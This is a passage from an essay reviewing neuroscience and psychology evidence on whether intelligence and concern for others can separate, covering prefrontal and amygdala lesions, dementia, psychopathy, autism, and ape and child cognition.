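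Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible. They then made 150 choices between resting, for one credit, and squeezing at 30% to 70% of their full strength, for two to ten credits. The credits were converted into money, which was for the participant in half of the choices and for a stranger in the other half. The participant had seen the stranger, who was really one of the researchers' assistants, only as a gloved hand waving from behind a door. Participants knew that the stranger would never find out who had earned the money, so they could not expect thanks. In a dictator game, someone who gives little may be either indifferent to the other player or keen on money. Here helping required effort instead of money, which makes these explanations easier to tell apart.

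The patients with damage to the region chose to work for the stranger less often than either comparison group did, but they chose to work for themselves about as often as those groups.

| Comparison group | Odds ratio, working for the stranger | Odds ratio, working for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Patients with damage elsewhere | 0.23 | 1.01 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If a healthy person accepted 80% of the offers to work for the stranger, the odds of accepting would be 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.33 would lower those odds to about 1.3 to 1, which means accepting 57% of offers.

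Even when the patients chose to help, they sometimes didn't squeeze hard enough. They succeeded 95% of the time for themselves but only 87% of the time for the stranger, compared with 98% and 97% for healthy people. Weak hands can't explain this gap, because weakness would have affected both conditions.

The odds ratios are imprecise, as the standard errors imply that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.92 for the estimate of 0.33, and from about 0.25 to 4 for the estimate of 1.01. The total credits are better evidence. Patients earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24% less than patients injured elsewhere. For themselves, they earned only 5% less than healthy people and the same as patients injured elsewhere. The gap between what they earned for themselves and for the stranger was reliably wider than in either comparison group.

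The injury also changed how patients weighed effort, whether the money went to them or to the stranger. Healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and 64% of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81% and 63%, so the patients differed mainly in turning down more easy work. On this measure, though, they did not differ clearly from patients with injuries elsewhere in the brain.

Where the damage was within the region also mattered. Patients with damage close to the midline were less willing than others to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side showed the reverse pattern compared with patients whose damage was elsewhere in the region, which does not mean that they became kinder than healthy people. Some points on the maps also represent as few as five patients. But if the result holds up, calling the whole region a centre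 for concern is misleading.

The number-and-letter joining task measures attention and mental flexibility, but very little planning. Lockwood and colleagues therefore give good evidence that concern for a stranger can fall without a general loss of drive or attention, but they do not show that it can fall while every part of instrumental capacity stays intact.

### Learning what helps someone else

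Helping people often means finding out what benefits them. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), 28 patients with damage to that region repeatedly chose between two symbols. One symbol earned points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some rounds the points became money for the patient, in some they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worthless. The comparison groups were 21 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people.

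The patients learned less well when playing for the stranger than when playing for no one. They picked the better symbol 57% of the time for the stranger, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did beat chance when playing for no one, so they could learn this kind of task. Neither comparison group did worse for the stranger than for no one.

But the patients' learning for themselves had changed too. Unlike both comparison groups, they did not learn better for their own money than for worthless points. A loss of interest in all rewards would explain this, but not why they did worse when a stranger stood to gain than when nobody did. The results agree with those of Lockwood and colleagues but do not independently confirm them, because both teams recruited from the same database of 453 neurological patients and probably tested many of the same people.

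### Injuries early in life

Someone who damages this region at 50 has already had decades to learn right from wrong. Injuries in infancy show what happens when the damage comes before that learning. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), by Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, describes two adults who suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but treated other people very badly. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. One possible explanation is that children need to care about others, or at least about blame and punishment, to acquire moral understanding, but adults can keep that understanding after they stop caring.

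Boes and colleagues describe a boy, B.W., who was born with a malformation of the region on the left side. His verbal IQ was 94 and his non-verbal IQ 116. He persuaded friends to steal money from their parents for him. At 11 he entered hospital saying he wanted to kill himself and heard voices, which he later denied. The staff came to suspect that he was bargaining for a mobile phone, an electric scooter and his own bedroom. A day after his father restrained him, he crept up on his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His parents were caring, and the siblings the researchers assessed had no such problems, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

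B.W. had some moral understanding. He reasoned at Kohlberg's lowest level, mainly about avoiding trouble for himself, but he rated moral wrongs as worse than breaches of convention and cited pain as a reason not to punch someone. He manipulated people skilfully, but he was less like Ray, the pension fraudster, than this suggests, because he had lost part of his instrumental capacity along with his concern for others. He had difficulty with a planning puzzle, and in a gambling task he never learned which packs of cards lost money in the long run. Nor did he learn from punishment. Between the ages of seven and nine, he would repeat misbehaviour that his parents had punished the day before.

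B.W. is only one boy, and his case is complicated by epilepsy and by abnormal cells that surgeons later found in and around his left amygdala. Boes and colleagues also mention two adults with damage of similar size and position whose everyday conduct was close to normal. That may be because they were injured later in life, but doctors are also more likely to publish a dramatic case like B.W.'s than an uneventful one.

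Another case shows that a person can behave badly towards others after a brain injury and still feel remorse. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada et al., 2013) describes a Brazilian man who was hit on the head by an iron bar at a sawmill when he was nine. He had been a well-mannered boy and an excellent student, but became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult he had an IQ of 109 and could recite long passages of the Bible, yet he punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends over something trivial. Afterwards he felt guilty and had suicidal thoughts.

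This man still had some moral motivation, but he could not control his impulses. His behaviour alone would make him and B.W. look equally callous. Bahia and colleagues suggest that he may still have been able to feel guilt because he was old enough at nine to have learned most social rules, or because the injury spared much of the left side of his prefrontal cortex.

### Patients' answers to sacrificial dilemmas

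People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex answer many moral questions normally. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, the exceptions are dilemmas in which someone must cause serious bodily harm with his own hands, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several others. The patients endorse such acts more often and more quickly than other people, and sweat less while deciding, which suggests weaker emotion. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* points out that one well-known study of this kind had only six patients. But *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* links the same kind of answer to shrinkage of the same region in people with dementia.

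As with healthy people, such answers may mean only that the patients find harming the one person less upsetting. Their reduced sweating and their reluctance to exert themselves for a stranger both fit that explanation.

These patients also sometimes act against their own financial interest. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. A player who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. It concludes that a simple dulling of emotion cannot explain both these rejections and the patients' responses to the dilemmas, though it adds that the game involved real money and the dilemmas were imaginary.

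The patients also tend to judge acts by their results and to neglect intentions. If a woman puts what she believes is poison into a colleague's coffee, and it turns out to be sugar, most people still think she has done something terrible. Patients with this injury are more inclined to excuse her because nobody was hurt. So even an injury in adulthood partly impairs moral understanding. The review suggests that the patients struggle to take account of anything they cannot currently perceive, such as someone's intention or the future effect of an act. This difficulty could explain both their poor decisions for themselves and their neglect of other people. If so, prudence and concern for others would depend on the same mechanism.

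Damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, has the opposite effect on judgments about moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did and were more emotionally aroused during the task. The contrast does not show whether planning and concern can fail separately, as a double dissociation would, because approving of a sacrifice is not an ability that one group has kept and the other has lost.

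### Conflicting results from the amygdala

The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, helps people recognise fear, among other things. Some theorists have blamed its malfunction for callousness. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) studied how generosity changes with social distance, from a close friend to a stranger. They tested five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had damaged one part of the amygdala, the basolateral amygdala.

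Kalenscher writes in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that the five patients were less generous overall than other people. Most of them would still give to those closest to them, but their generosity fell more steeply than other people's as the recipient became more distant. One patient was ungenerous even to her closest friend. Differences in personality and empathy did not explain the results. Kalenscher concludes that the damage disturbed the way people adjust their altruism to different recipients, but did not abolish altruism itself.

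Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, found no statistically significant differences in willingness to empathize among 21 patients with damage to the amygdala on one side, patients injured elsewhere, and healthy people. In one task, participants made 40 choices between two decks of cards. With one deck, they had to look at a photograph of a child and share the child's feelings. With the other, they only had to describe the child's appearance. The amygdala patients chose to share feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for patients injured elsewhere and 52% for healthy people. In a second task, about imagining someone else's reaction to a picture, the figures were 37%, 32% and 40%.

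However, with groups this size, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Scores on the two tasks were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so the tasks can hardly both measure one general willingness to empathise. Choosing a card also takes little effort and helps nobody, and Ray might choose to study a customer's feelings every time.

Scheffer and colleagues also describe a patient known as SM, whose amygdala is damaged on both sides. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, although she was poor, and walked miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. An earlier group study by van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, also found unusual generosity after damage to the same part of the amygdala that Kalenscher studied. Van Honk is an author of both papers. Because an investment, unlike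 a gift, may bring a return, the patients may have been too trusting in this study and ungenerous in Kalenscher's. With so few patients, chance could also explain the disagreement.

Current evidence suggests that the amygdala is not necessary for caring about others, though damage to it may change whom people help and how much. Intelligence can also survive such damage. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* describes a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease who has lost almost all of her amygdala on both sides of the brain but has average intelligence and normal memory and attention.

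### Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease

The injuries above mostly reduce concern more than measured intelligence. If the two depend on different mechanisms, some patients should lose more intelligence than concern and resemble Joan, the disorganised food bank volunteer. Dementia is the most obvious place to look for such patients. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia begins with changes in conduct, including loss of empathy, and leads some patients to commit theft or other crimes.

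*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (Phan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 patients with frontotemporal dementia and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. The groups scored similarly on a short test of general cognition, averaging 20.8 and 19.1 out of 30. Relatives or other informants reported behaviour that risked breaking the law in 91% of the frontotemporal patients and 20% of the Alzheimer's patients. They also rated the patients' concern for others on a scale from 7 to 35, and the average was 14.5 for the frontotemporal patients and 24.9 for the Alzheimer's patients.

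The patients also chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. In some trials the shocks were for the patient and in others for someone else. The researchers assumed that each patient valued the more painful option at

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks,

where κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 considers only the money, and someone with a κ of 1 considers only the shocks. At 0.8, a person would want more than 4 units of money for each extra shock, while at 0.47 about 0.9 would do. The frontotemporal patients' κ for harming others was 0.33 lower than that of the Alzheimer's patients, which is the gap in this example.

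The patients' aversion to harming themselves (κ) was lower by almost the same amount, 0.32, so they may have become less sensitive to all bad outcomes, not specifically to other people's pain. They also knew the shocks were imaginary. Still, aversion to harming others was not clearly related to attention and reasoning scores, so confusion does not seem to explain the result.

A simpler test of giving produced a less clear contrast. In *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017) let participants give money to the experimenter at no cost to themselves. The 20 frontotemporal patients gave less than the 39 healthy people. The 15 Alzheimer's patients came in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The Alzheimer's patients had much worse memory than the frontotemporal patients, recalling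 an average of 1.9 words from a list of nine after ten minutes, compared with 4.7.

The Swedish men with lower test scores were less likely to donate to charity, so losing intellectual ability might be expected to reduce giving. But a fall in donations during dementia would be weak evidence of lost concern, because a person who forgets to pay the electricity bill will forget the charity too. *Brain macrostructure correlates of financial altruism in older adults without dementia* instead treats an increased tendency to give money to strangers as a possible early sign of Alzheimer's disease, one that may expose people to financial exploitation. Such giving would be prosocial in its effects, but it might come from failing judgement rather than greater kindness.

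### Whether the two fail separately

Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia come close to a double dissociation between memory and concern for others. Alzheimer's patients remember less than frontotemporal patients, but their families describe them as caring more about other people.

Memory is only a small part of instrumental capacity, and the evidence about planning and reasoning is weaker. Jenner, Reali and colleagues (2006), in *Can Cognitive and Behavioural Disorders Differentiate Frontal Variant-Frontotemporal Dementia From Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that among patients with equally severe dementia, those with Alzheimer's disease did worse on tests of executive function, the control of attention and action that planning requires, while those with frontotemporal dementia were more apathetic. That would be close to the pattern needed to show separability, but Phan and colleagues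 found no significant difference between the diseases on such tests. In Sturm and colleagues' study, patients with either disease were far slower than healthy people at a task like joining numbers and letters.

Head injuries provide some indirect support for separate mechanisms. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes research in which 61% of 89 people with head injuries reported little emotional empathy, compared with 31% of similar healthy people. Among the injured, empathy had no significant relationship with verbal ability, mental flexibility or executive function. The result depends on self-reported empathy, which is a particular problem here because brain injuries often reduce self-awareness.

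Nobody has yet shown a convincing double dissociation between instrumental capacity and moral motivation. Brain injury can sharply reduce concern for others while leaving intelligence test scores normal, but many of these patients also manage their own affairs badly, which such tests do not detect. A double dissociation would also require patients who plan poorly but still work as hard for a stranger as healthy people do. Researchers could look for them by giving people with Alzheimer's disease a planning test and the handle-squeezing task, provided the patients could remember whom they were squeezing for.

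## Psychopathy and autism

Some people who have never had a brain injury show little guilt or concern for others throughout their lives. In the early nineteenth century the French psychiatrist Philippe Pinel called this condition "insanity without delirium", according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*. The name suggests a mind that reasons normally but has no conscience. Psychiatrists now call the condition psychopathy, and many philosophers have treated it as the clearest case of intelligence without morality.

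### How clinicians diagnose psychopathy

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. They score a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and a total of at least 30 out of 40 counts as psychopathy. According to Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, the average person scores about 4, and under 1% of the population are psychopaths, most of them men. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives estimates of 10% to 35% for prisoners.

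Most of the items belong to four groups. Interpersonal items include lying and superficial charm, and affective items include callousness and lack of guilt. Lifestyle items include impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals, and antisocial items include poor self-control and a criminal record.

None of the items concerns intelligence. Wonderly reports that psychopaths typically score at or above average on intelligence tests and that many manipulate people skilfully. The surveys of the dark triad found that psychopathy and intelligence are almost uncorrelated in the general population.

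Ray, the pension fraudster, would probably not count as a psychopath. The interpersonal and affective groups contain four items each, so the maximum score on all eight would give him only 16 points. He would need another 14 from the remaining 12 items, most of which concern impulsive, irresponsible or criminal behaviour. Ray plans months ahead and has never been caught, so he would struggle to score that many. The checklist therefore picks out people who are both callous and reckless, which makes it hard to tell which of the two traits explains their other problems.

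Outside prisons and hospitals, researchers mostly use questionnaires that measure psychopathic traits by degree. Few respondents would come close to a diagnosis.

### Moral and conventional rules

Wearing pyjamas to class is fine if the school allows it, but most people think hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel called the rule about pyjamas conventional and the rule about hitting moral. In tests based on his work, people say how serious an offence is, why it is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. Children can tell the two kinds of rule apart by age three or four.

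*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes a 1995 study in which the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder" could tell moral rules from conventional ones. The psychopaths in his small sample did not do so reliably. Blair proposed that they lacked empathy, and so did not see a victim's suffering as a reason in itself not to hurt someone. They would then regard hitting someone much as other people regard parking on a double yellow line.

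But Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake from the one this explanation predicts. Someone who thinks hitting is merely against the rules should say that it becomes acceptable when the rules change. The psychopaths tended to say that every offence, even a conventional one, was wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed to get released sooner. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers could also mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

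Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, then asking which ones. Prisoners with higher total scores on the checklist did no worse than the others, but those with higher scores on its affective items did worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance.

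Levy objects that this version asked prisoners to predict what most people think. An anthropologist can describe a society's morals accurately without sharing them, and a bright prisoner could do the same. If Levy is right, the result shows that intelligence can produce much moral understanding, at least of the kind Ray has, but it doesn't show that the prisoners accepted the rules they identified.

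The test may not be a good measure of moral understanding. The rule against punching people is a moral one, but boxers can waive their right not to be punched. May's *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (2018) describes an experiment in which most participants thought physical abuse in military training was very bad only if government policy prohibited it. By Turiel's criterion, these ordinary people were treating a rule against abuse as conventional.

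### Knowing right from wrong without caring

In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser argued that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. They gave sacrificial dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups thought it less acceptable to harm someone through physical contact, such as pushing, than from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the other two groups.

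This study is weak evidence that psychopaths' moral judgement is normal. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) lists it as having 32 people and a correlation of 0.02 between psychopathy and unusual answers. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.37. The dilemmas also did not test whether the offenders cared about right and wrong. The evidence that the offenders didn't care is their conduct and their diagnosis.

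Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, tried to separate moral judgment from moral choice. They gave ten sacrificial dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether diverting the fumes was acceptable and whether they would do it.

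Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice the one person, but not reliably more likely to call it acceptable. Each ten-point rise on the part of the questionnaire about callousness and manipulation raised the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about 49%, and the odds of approving it by only about 9%. This pattern would fit if the traits affected moral motivation but not moral understanding. But both estimates are imprecise, and chance could explain the difference between them. The students were also not psychopaths, and they were only predicting what they would do. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites a second study with the same pattern, as well as evidence that people with psychopathic traits find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do.

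Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, doubt that psychopathic people who choose to sacrifice one person to save several do so out of greater concern for the several. They think it more likely that these people are less troubled by harming the one. They also point out that people who are merely quick to act can appear to want to save the most lives, because in the usual dilemmas saving the larger number always requires doing something. They therefore recommend adding cases in which it requires doing nothing. For example, a man is about to fall off a bridge into the path of a trolley, and his body would stop it before it reached five other people. Someone who wants to save the most lives will let him fall, while someone who is merely quick to act will grab his arm, even though they would push a man off the bridge in the usual dilemma.

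Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, covering 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with atypical moral decisions, here meaning a greater willingness to sacrifice someone, and 0.10 with deficits in moral reasoning on tests based on Kohlberg's stages. They describe both correlations as statistically significant in their summary, but the p-value for moral reasoning was 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

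Even these small correlations may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when they found a deficit. Only about a tenth of participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings, so the figures mostly describe ordinary people with varying levels of psychopathic traits. However, the results did not differ reliably between types of sample.

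The correlations were somewhat larger when researchers asked which considerations matter. In a separate analysis of six studies, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (−0.26) and whether it is fair (−0.17), but hardly less to loyalty (−0.07). These answers may reflect what people care about more than what they understand.

Total scores may also hide differences between callous and impulsive people. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which the more impulsive and antisocial men appealed to advanced moral principles less often, while those with the greatest emotional deficits did so more often. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that someone can reason well about moral principles without caring about other people.

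Psychopathic people may still misjudge some kinds of harm. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles and reveal little about how people judge causing distress. Someone could learn from general rules that threats are wrong without understanding how bad it is to frighten another person.

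### How well psychopathic people read others

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is recognising what others think and feel, from affective empathy, which is sharing their feelings. Many researchers have thought that cognitive empathy, a part of social cognition, is intact in psychopaths, which would help to explain how they manipulate people. Two recent meta-analyses give reason to doubt that it is intact.

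Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies of the dark triad in 5,328 healthy volunteers.

| Trait | Correlation with cognitive empathy | Correlation with affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Narcissism | 0.06 | −0.13 |

People with more psychopathic traits reported less of both kinds of empathy, but the results for cognitive empathy varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.64 to 0.18. All the studies relied on questionnaires, and Shukla and Upadhyay cite research suggesting that such answers reflect people's motivation to empathise more than their ability to. Someone who never wonders what his colleagues are feeling will score low, even if he could work it out whenever he needed something from them.

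Tests with right and wrong answers partly avoid this problem. In one common test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between psychopathic traits and performance on tests of this kind. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions alone, the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant. Low motivation could also lower these scores.

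Psychopathic people are probably a little worse than average at reading others. This counts against both the view that their social cognition is intact and the popular idea that it is unusually good. But there are many exceptions, because the correlation between psychopathic traits and reading others is only −0.13. A correlation of that size implies that about 46% of people above the median in psychopathic traits would also be above the median in reading others, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

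The difficulty may be greatest with the feelings that victims show. May cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people with psychopathy and related disorders had trouble recognising sad and fearful faces. Wonderly quotes a rapist who knew his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He identified the emotion correctly but judged how bad it was by his own mild experience of it.

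### The comparison with autism

Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and social interaction, often along with intense interests and a preference for routine. Blair (2005) contrasted autism with psychopathy in a review of research on empathy. He concluded that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy, but that their difficulty with emotional empathy is less clear. He also concluded that psychopaths clearly have difficulty with one form of emotional empathy but show no sign of difficulty with cognitive empathy. May adds that autistic people are not particularly aggressive or immoral, and that many autistic children distinguish moral from conventional rules.

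This looks like a double dissociation between social cognition and concern for others. The later evidence that psychopathic people are slightly worse than average at reading minds does not undermine it, as long as they still find this easier than autistic people do and care less about others.

However, social cognition is only one part of instrumental capacity. An autistic engineer may misread her colleagues but be excellent at planning a bridge. The contrast between psychopathy and autism therefore suggests that understanding people is separable from caring about them, but it doesn't show whether planning is also separable from caring.

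The comparison also oversimplifies autistic people. They differ greatly from one another, and many read other people well. Joan, the food bank volunteer, has no autism diagnosis, but she misread the widower she was trying to cheer up. Plenty of autistic people would have noticed that he wanted her to leave. Some of autistic people's difficulty with others' emotions may come from alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which is common among autistic people but far from universal.

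Autistic and non-autistic people also misunderstand each other, which the autistic sociologist Damian Milton calls the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people often misread autistic people, but the standard tests don't measure this because they mostly ask autistic people to interpret non-autistic characters and faces. The idea that autistic people have especially firm moral concern is a generalisation too. Some are very kind and some are selfish, as in any large group, and a person can be both autistic and callous.

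### Feeling or reason

Philosophers have used both conditions to argue about whether morality depends on feeling or on reason. Sentimentalists, following Hume, hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. The sentimentalist Jesse Prinz argues that psychopaths feel too little fear and sadness to acquire guilt or distress at others' suffering, and so cannot make moral judgements. Shaun Nichols adds that psychopaths reason well but do badly on Turiel's test, whereas young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities do well on it. He concludes that emotional deficits explain psychopaths' moral failings better than any defect of reasoning does.

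This argument depends on psychopaths having badly impaired moral judgement, but the correlations that Marshall and colleagues found are too small to support that. It also depends on psychopaths reasoning well, which the philosopher Heidi Maibom denies. As Wonderly explains, Maibom points out that psychopaths have poor attention, overrate their abilities, and struggle to change their behaviour when it stops working. Such a person will often fail to do what his goals require or to allow for the foreseeable results of his actions. He will also have trouble applying Kant's categorical imperative.

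Maibom also replies to Prinz that if a lack of fear prevents a child from learning through punishment, the child has a problem with learning, and learning from experience is a rational ability. Part of the dispute is therefore verbal, since both sides can accept that weak emotions lead to poor moral learning but disagree about whether to count that as a failure of feeling or of reason.

A more serious problem for Maibom is that many people, including many teenagers, are distractible, impulsive and overconfident without being callous. The Brazilian man who had injured his brain as a boy could not control his temper, but he felt guilty after punching his son. Poor practical reason may explain why psychopaths act recklessly, but it does not seem enough to explain why they don't mind hurting people.

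Jeanette Kennett, another philosopher, argues that autism supports a Kantian account of morality. If morality depended on sympathy, as Hume thought, people who find it hard to enter into others' feelings should be morally indifferent. Yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing, and some work out what it is by reasoning explicitly about rules and fairness. Kennett takes this as evidence that the core moral motive is a concern to act according to reason. Psychopaths lack this concern, which she thinks is the main explanation for their behavior.

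Kennett's argument works only if autistic people lack the feelings that Hume had in mind. On Blair's account, they mainly have difficulty recognising what others feel. An autistic man may not notice that his sister is miserable, but be very upset when she tells him. A sentimentalist can say that sympathy moves this man as it moves anyone else, once he knows how she feels. Better evidence for Kennett would be people who feel little for others, even when they know that others are suffering, but still treat them well on principle. Such people may well exist, autistic or not, but a general contrast between autism and psychopathy does not identify them.

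May suggests a compromise that still favours reason. Emotions may help children learn morality by directing their attention to what matters, even if adults who have learned it can judge without them. This fits the brain injury cases, in which damage in infancy seemed to impair moral understanding more than damage in adulthood did.

Psychopaths also come up in the debate about moral internalism, because they resemble the indifferent amoralist. Internalists reply that psychopaths only repeat what other people call wrong. Levy likewise predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain by pretending would deny that some moral rules bind them. Wonderly observes that to settle the matter, both sides would need a test of sincere moral judgement that does not assume an answer about motivation, and they have not agreed on one.

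### Whether psychopaths serve their own ends

One of the psychopaths Hare described was on his way to a party when he decided to buy some beer and found that he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Another broke into a house, beat the old man who lived there because he wouldn't stop shouting, and then lay down and slept until the police woke him.

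Kennett accepts that psychopaths can choose means to their immediate ends, but thinks they have no coherent idea of what they want in the long term. A psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and decide later that day to be a doctor instead, without the training for either. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation. The figure is high partly because the checklist used to assess psychopathy gives points for a criminal record, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths are good at getting what they want.

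The robber took a large risk to save himself a walk. This was a poor choice even if he wanted beer at once and cared nothing about next year, because an arrest would have kept him from the party that same evening. Harm to his future would not be enough to show that he chose poorly, since, as Korsgaard's argument about egoism showed, a requirement to take the means to one's ends does not by itself require anyone to value their own future.

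People with a diagnosis of psychopathy are therefore usually bad at pursuing their own goals over time, even though they do well on intelligence tests. This makes them poor examples of high instrumental capacity without moral motivation, and both sides in the philosophical dispute have reason to stop treating them as ideal ones.

Some philosophers, including Levy and Kennett, suggest that psychopaths' recklessness and callousness both stem from difficulty with "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. A man who cannot vividly imagine being in prison next year may disregard his future self much as he disregards other people. If this is right, prudence and concern for others depend on some of the same mental processes. There were also hints of this in the studies of prefrontal damage.

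Studies of diagnosed psychopaths are a poor way to test whether callousness and poor planning go together, because the diagnostic checklist largely selects people who have both. Researchers would need to choose people for their callousness alone, including some with no criminal record, and then measure how well they plan. Wonderly notes that some psychopaths escape prosecution and that a few reach positions of wealth and power. These people are the most likely to resemble Ray, but they seldom appear in studies of prisoners and would have little reason to volunteer for other studies.

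## Helping and problem solving across species and in young children

Intelligence varies far more between species than between people. If intelligence and helpfulness depended closely on each other, members of more intelligent species should help each other more. Nobody has shown that other animals act on moral principles, so comparing species gives evidence mainly about prosocial behaviour and the simpler motives behind it.

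### Two accounts of large brains

A large brain uses a lot of energy, so biologists want to know what benefit makes up for this. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates became intelligent mainly through competing with one another. Later writers called the result "Machiavellian intelligence". Moll and Tomasello's *Cooperation and human cognition* describes a kind of arms race, in which animals do better by outwitting rivals that are also trying to outwit them.

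Moll and Tomasello accept this account for other primates, but think cooperation produced what is distinctive about human intelligence. In their view, which they name after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, children learn to see things from several viewpoints by pursuing shared goals and communicating with others. Language and the understanding of false beliefs build on this.

The Machiavellian account predicts that social cognition can exist without concern for others. An ape that knows what its rival can see will get more food, but it gains nothing by caring whether the rival goes hungry. The shared-goals account predicts that a child who never wanted to do things with other people would fall behind in both thinking and kindness, but it allows thinking and kindness to separate later. Ray, the pension fraudster, may have learned to take other people's viewpoints by playing happily with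 his parents, and he now uses that skill to cheat.

Chimpanzees fit the Machiavellian account quite well. In experiments that Moll and Tomasello describe, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food went for the pieces that a barrier hid from the dominant animal. But when a person pointed to the container that held food, chimpanzees chose among the containers at random. They chose correctly when the person instead strained to reach the container, although the hand was in nearly the same position. They seem to understand that someone wants food, but not that someone might be telling them where it is.

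The two accounts differ less than they seem to. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* points out that monkeys and apes also live in cooperative groups, which protect them from predators. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated the evolution of small neural networks that had to decide when to cooperate. Selection for good decisions favoured greater intelligence, and the resulting intelligent strategies created selection for still more. Cooperation can therefore start a Machiavellian arms race, and an animal whose intelligence evolved through cooperation may still be calculating about when to cooperate.

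### The same tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding tools, and the social tests involved copying a solution, following gestures and working out what someone was trying to do.

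| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

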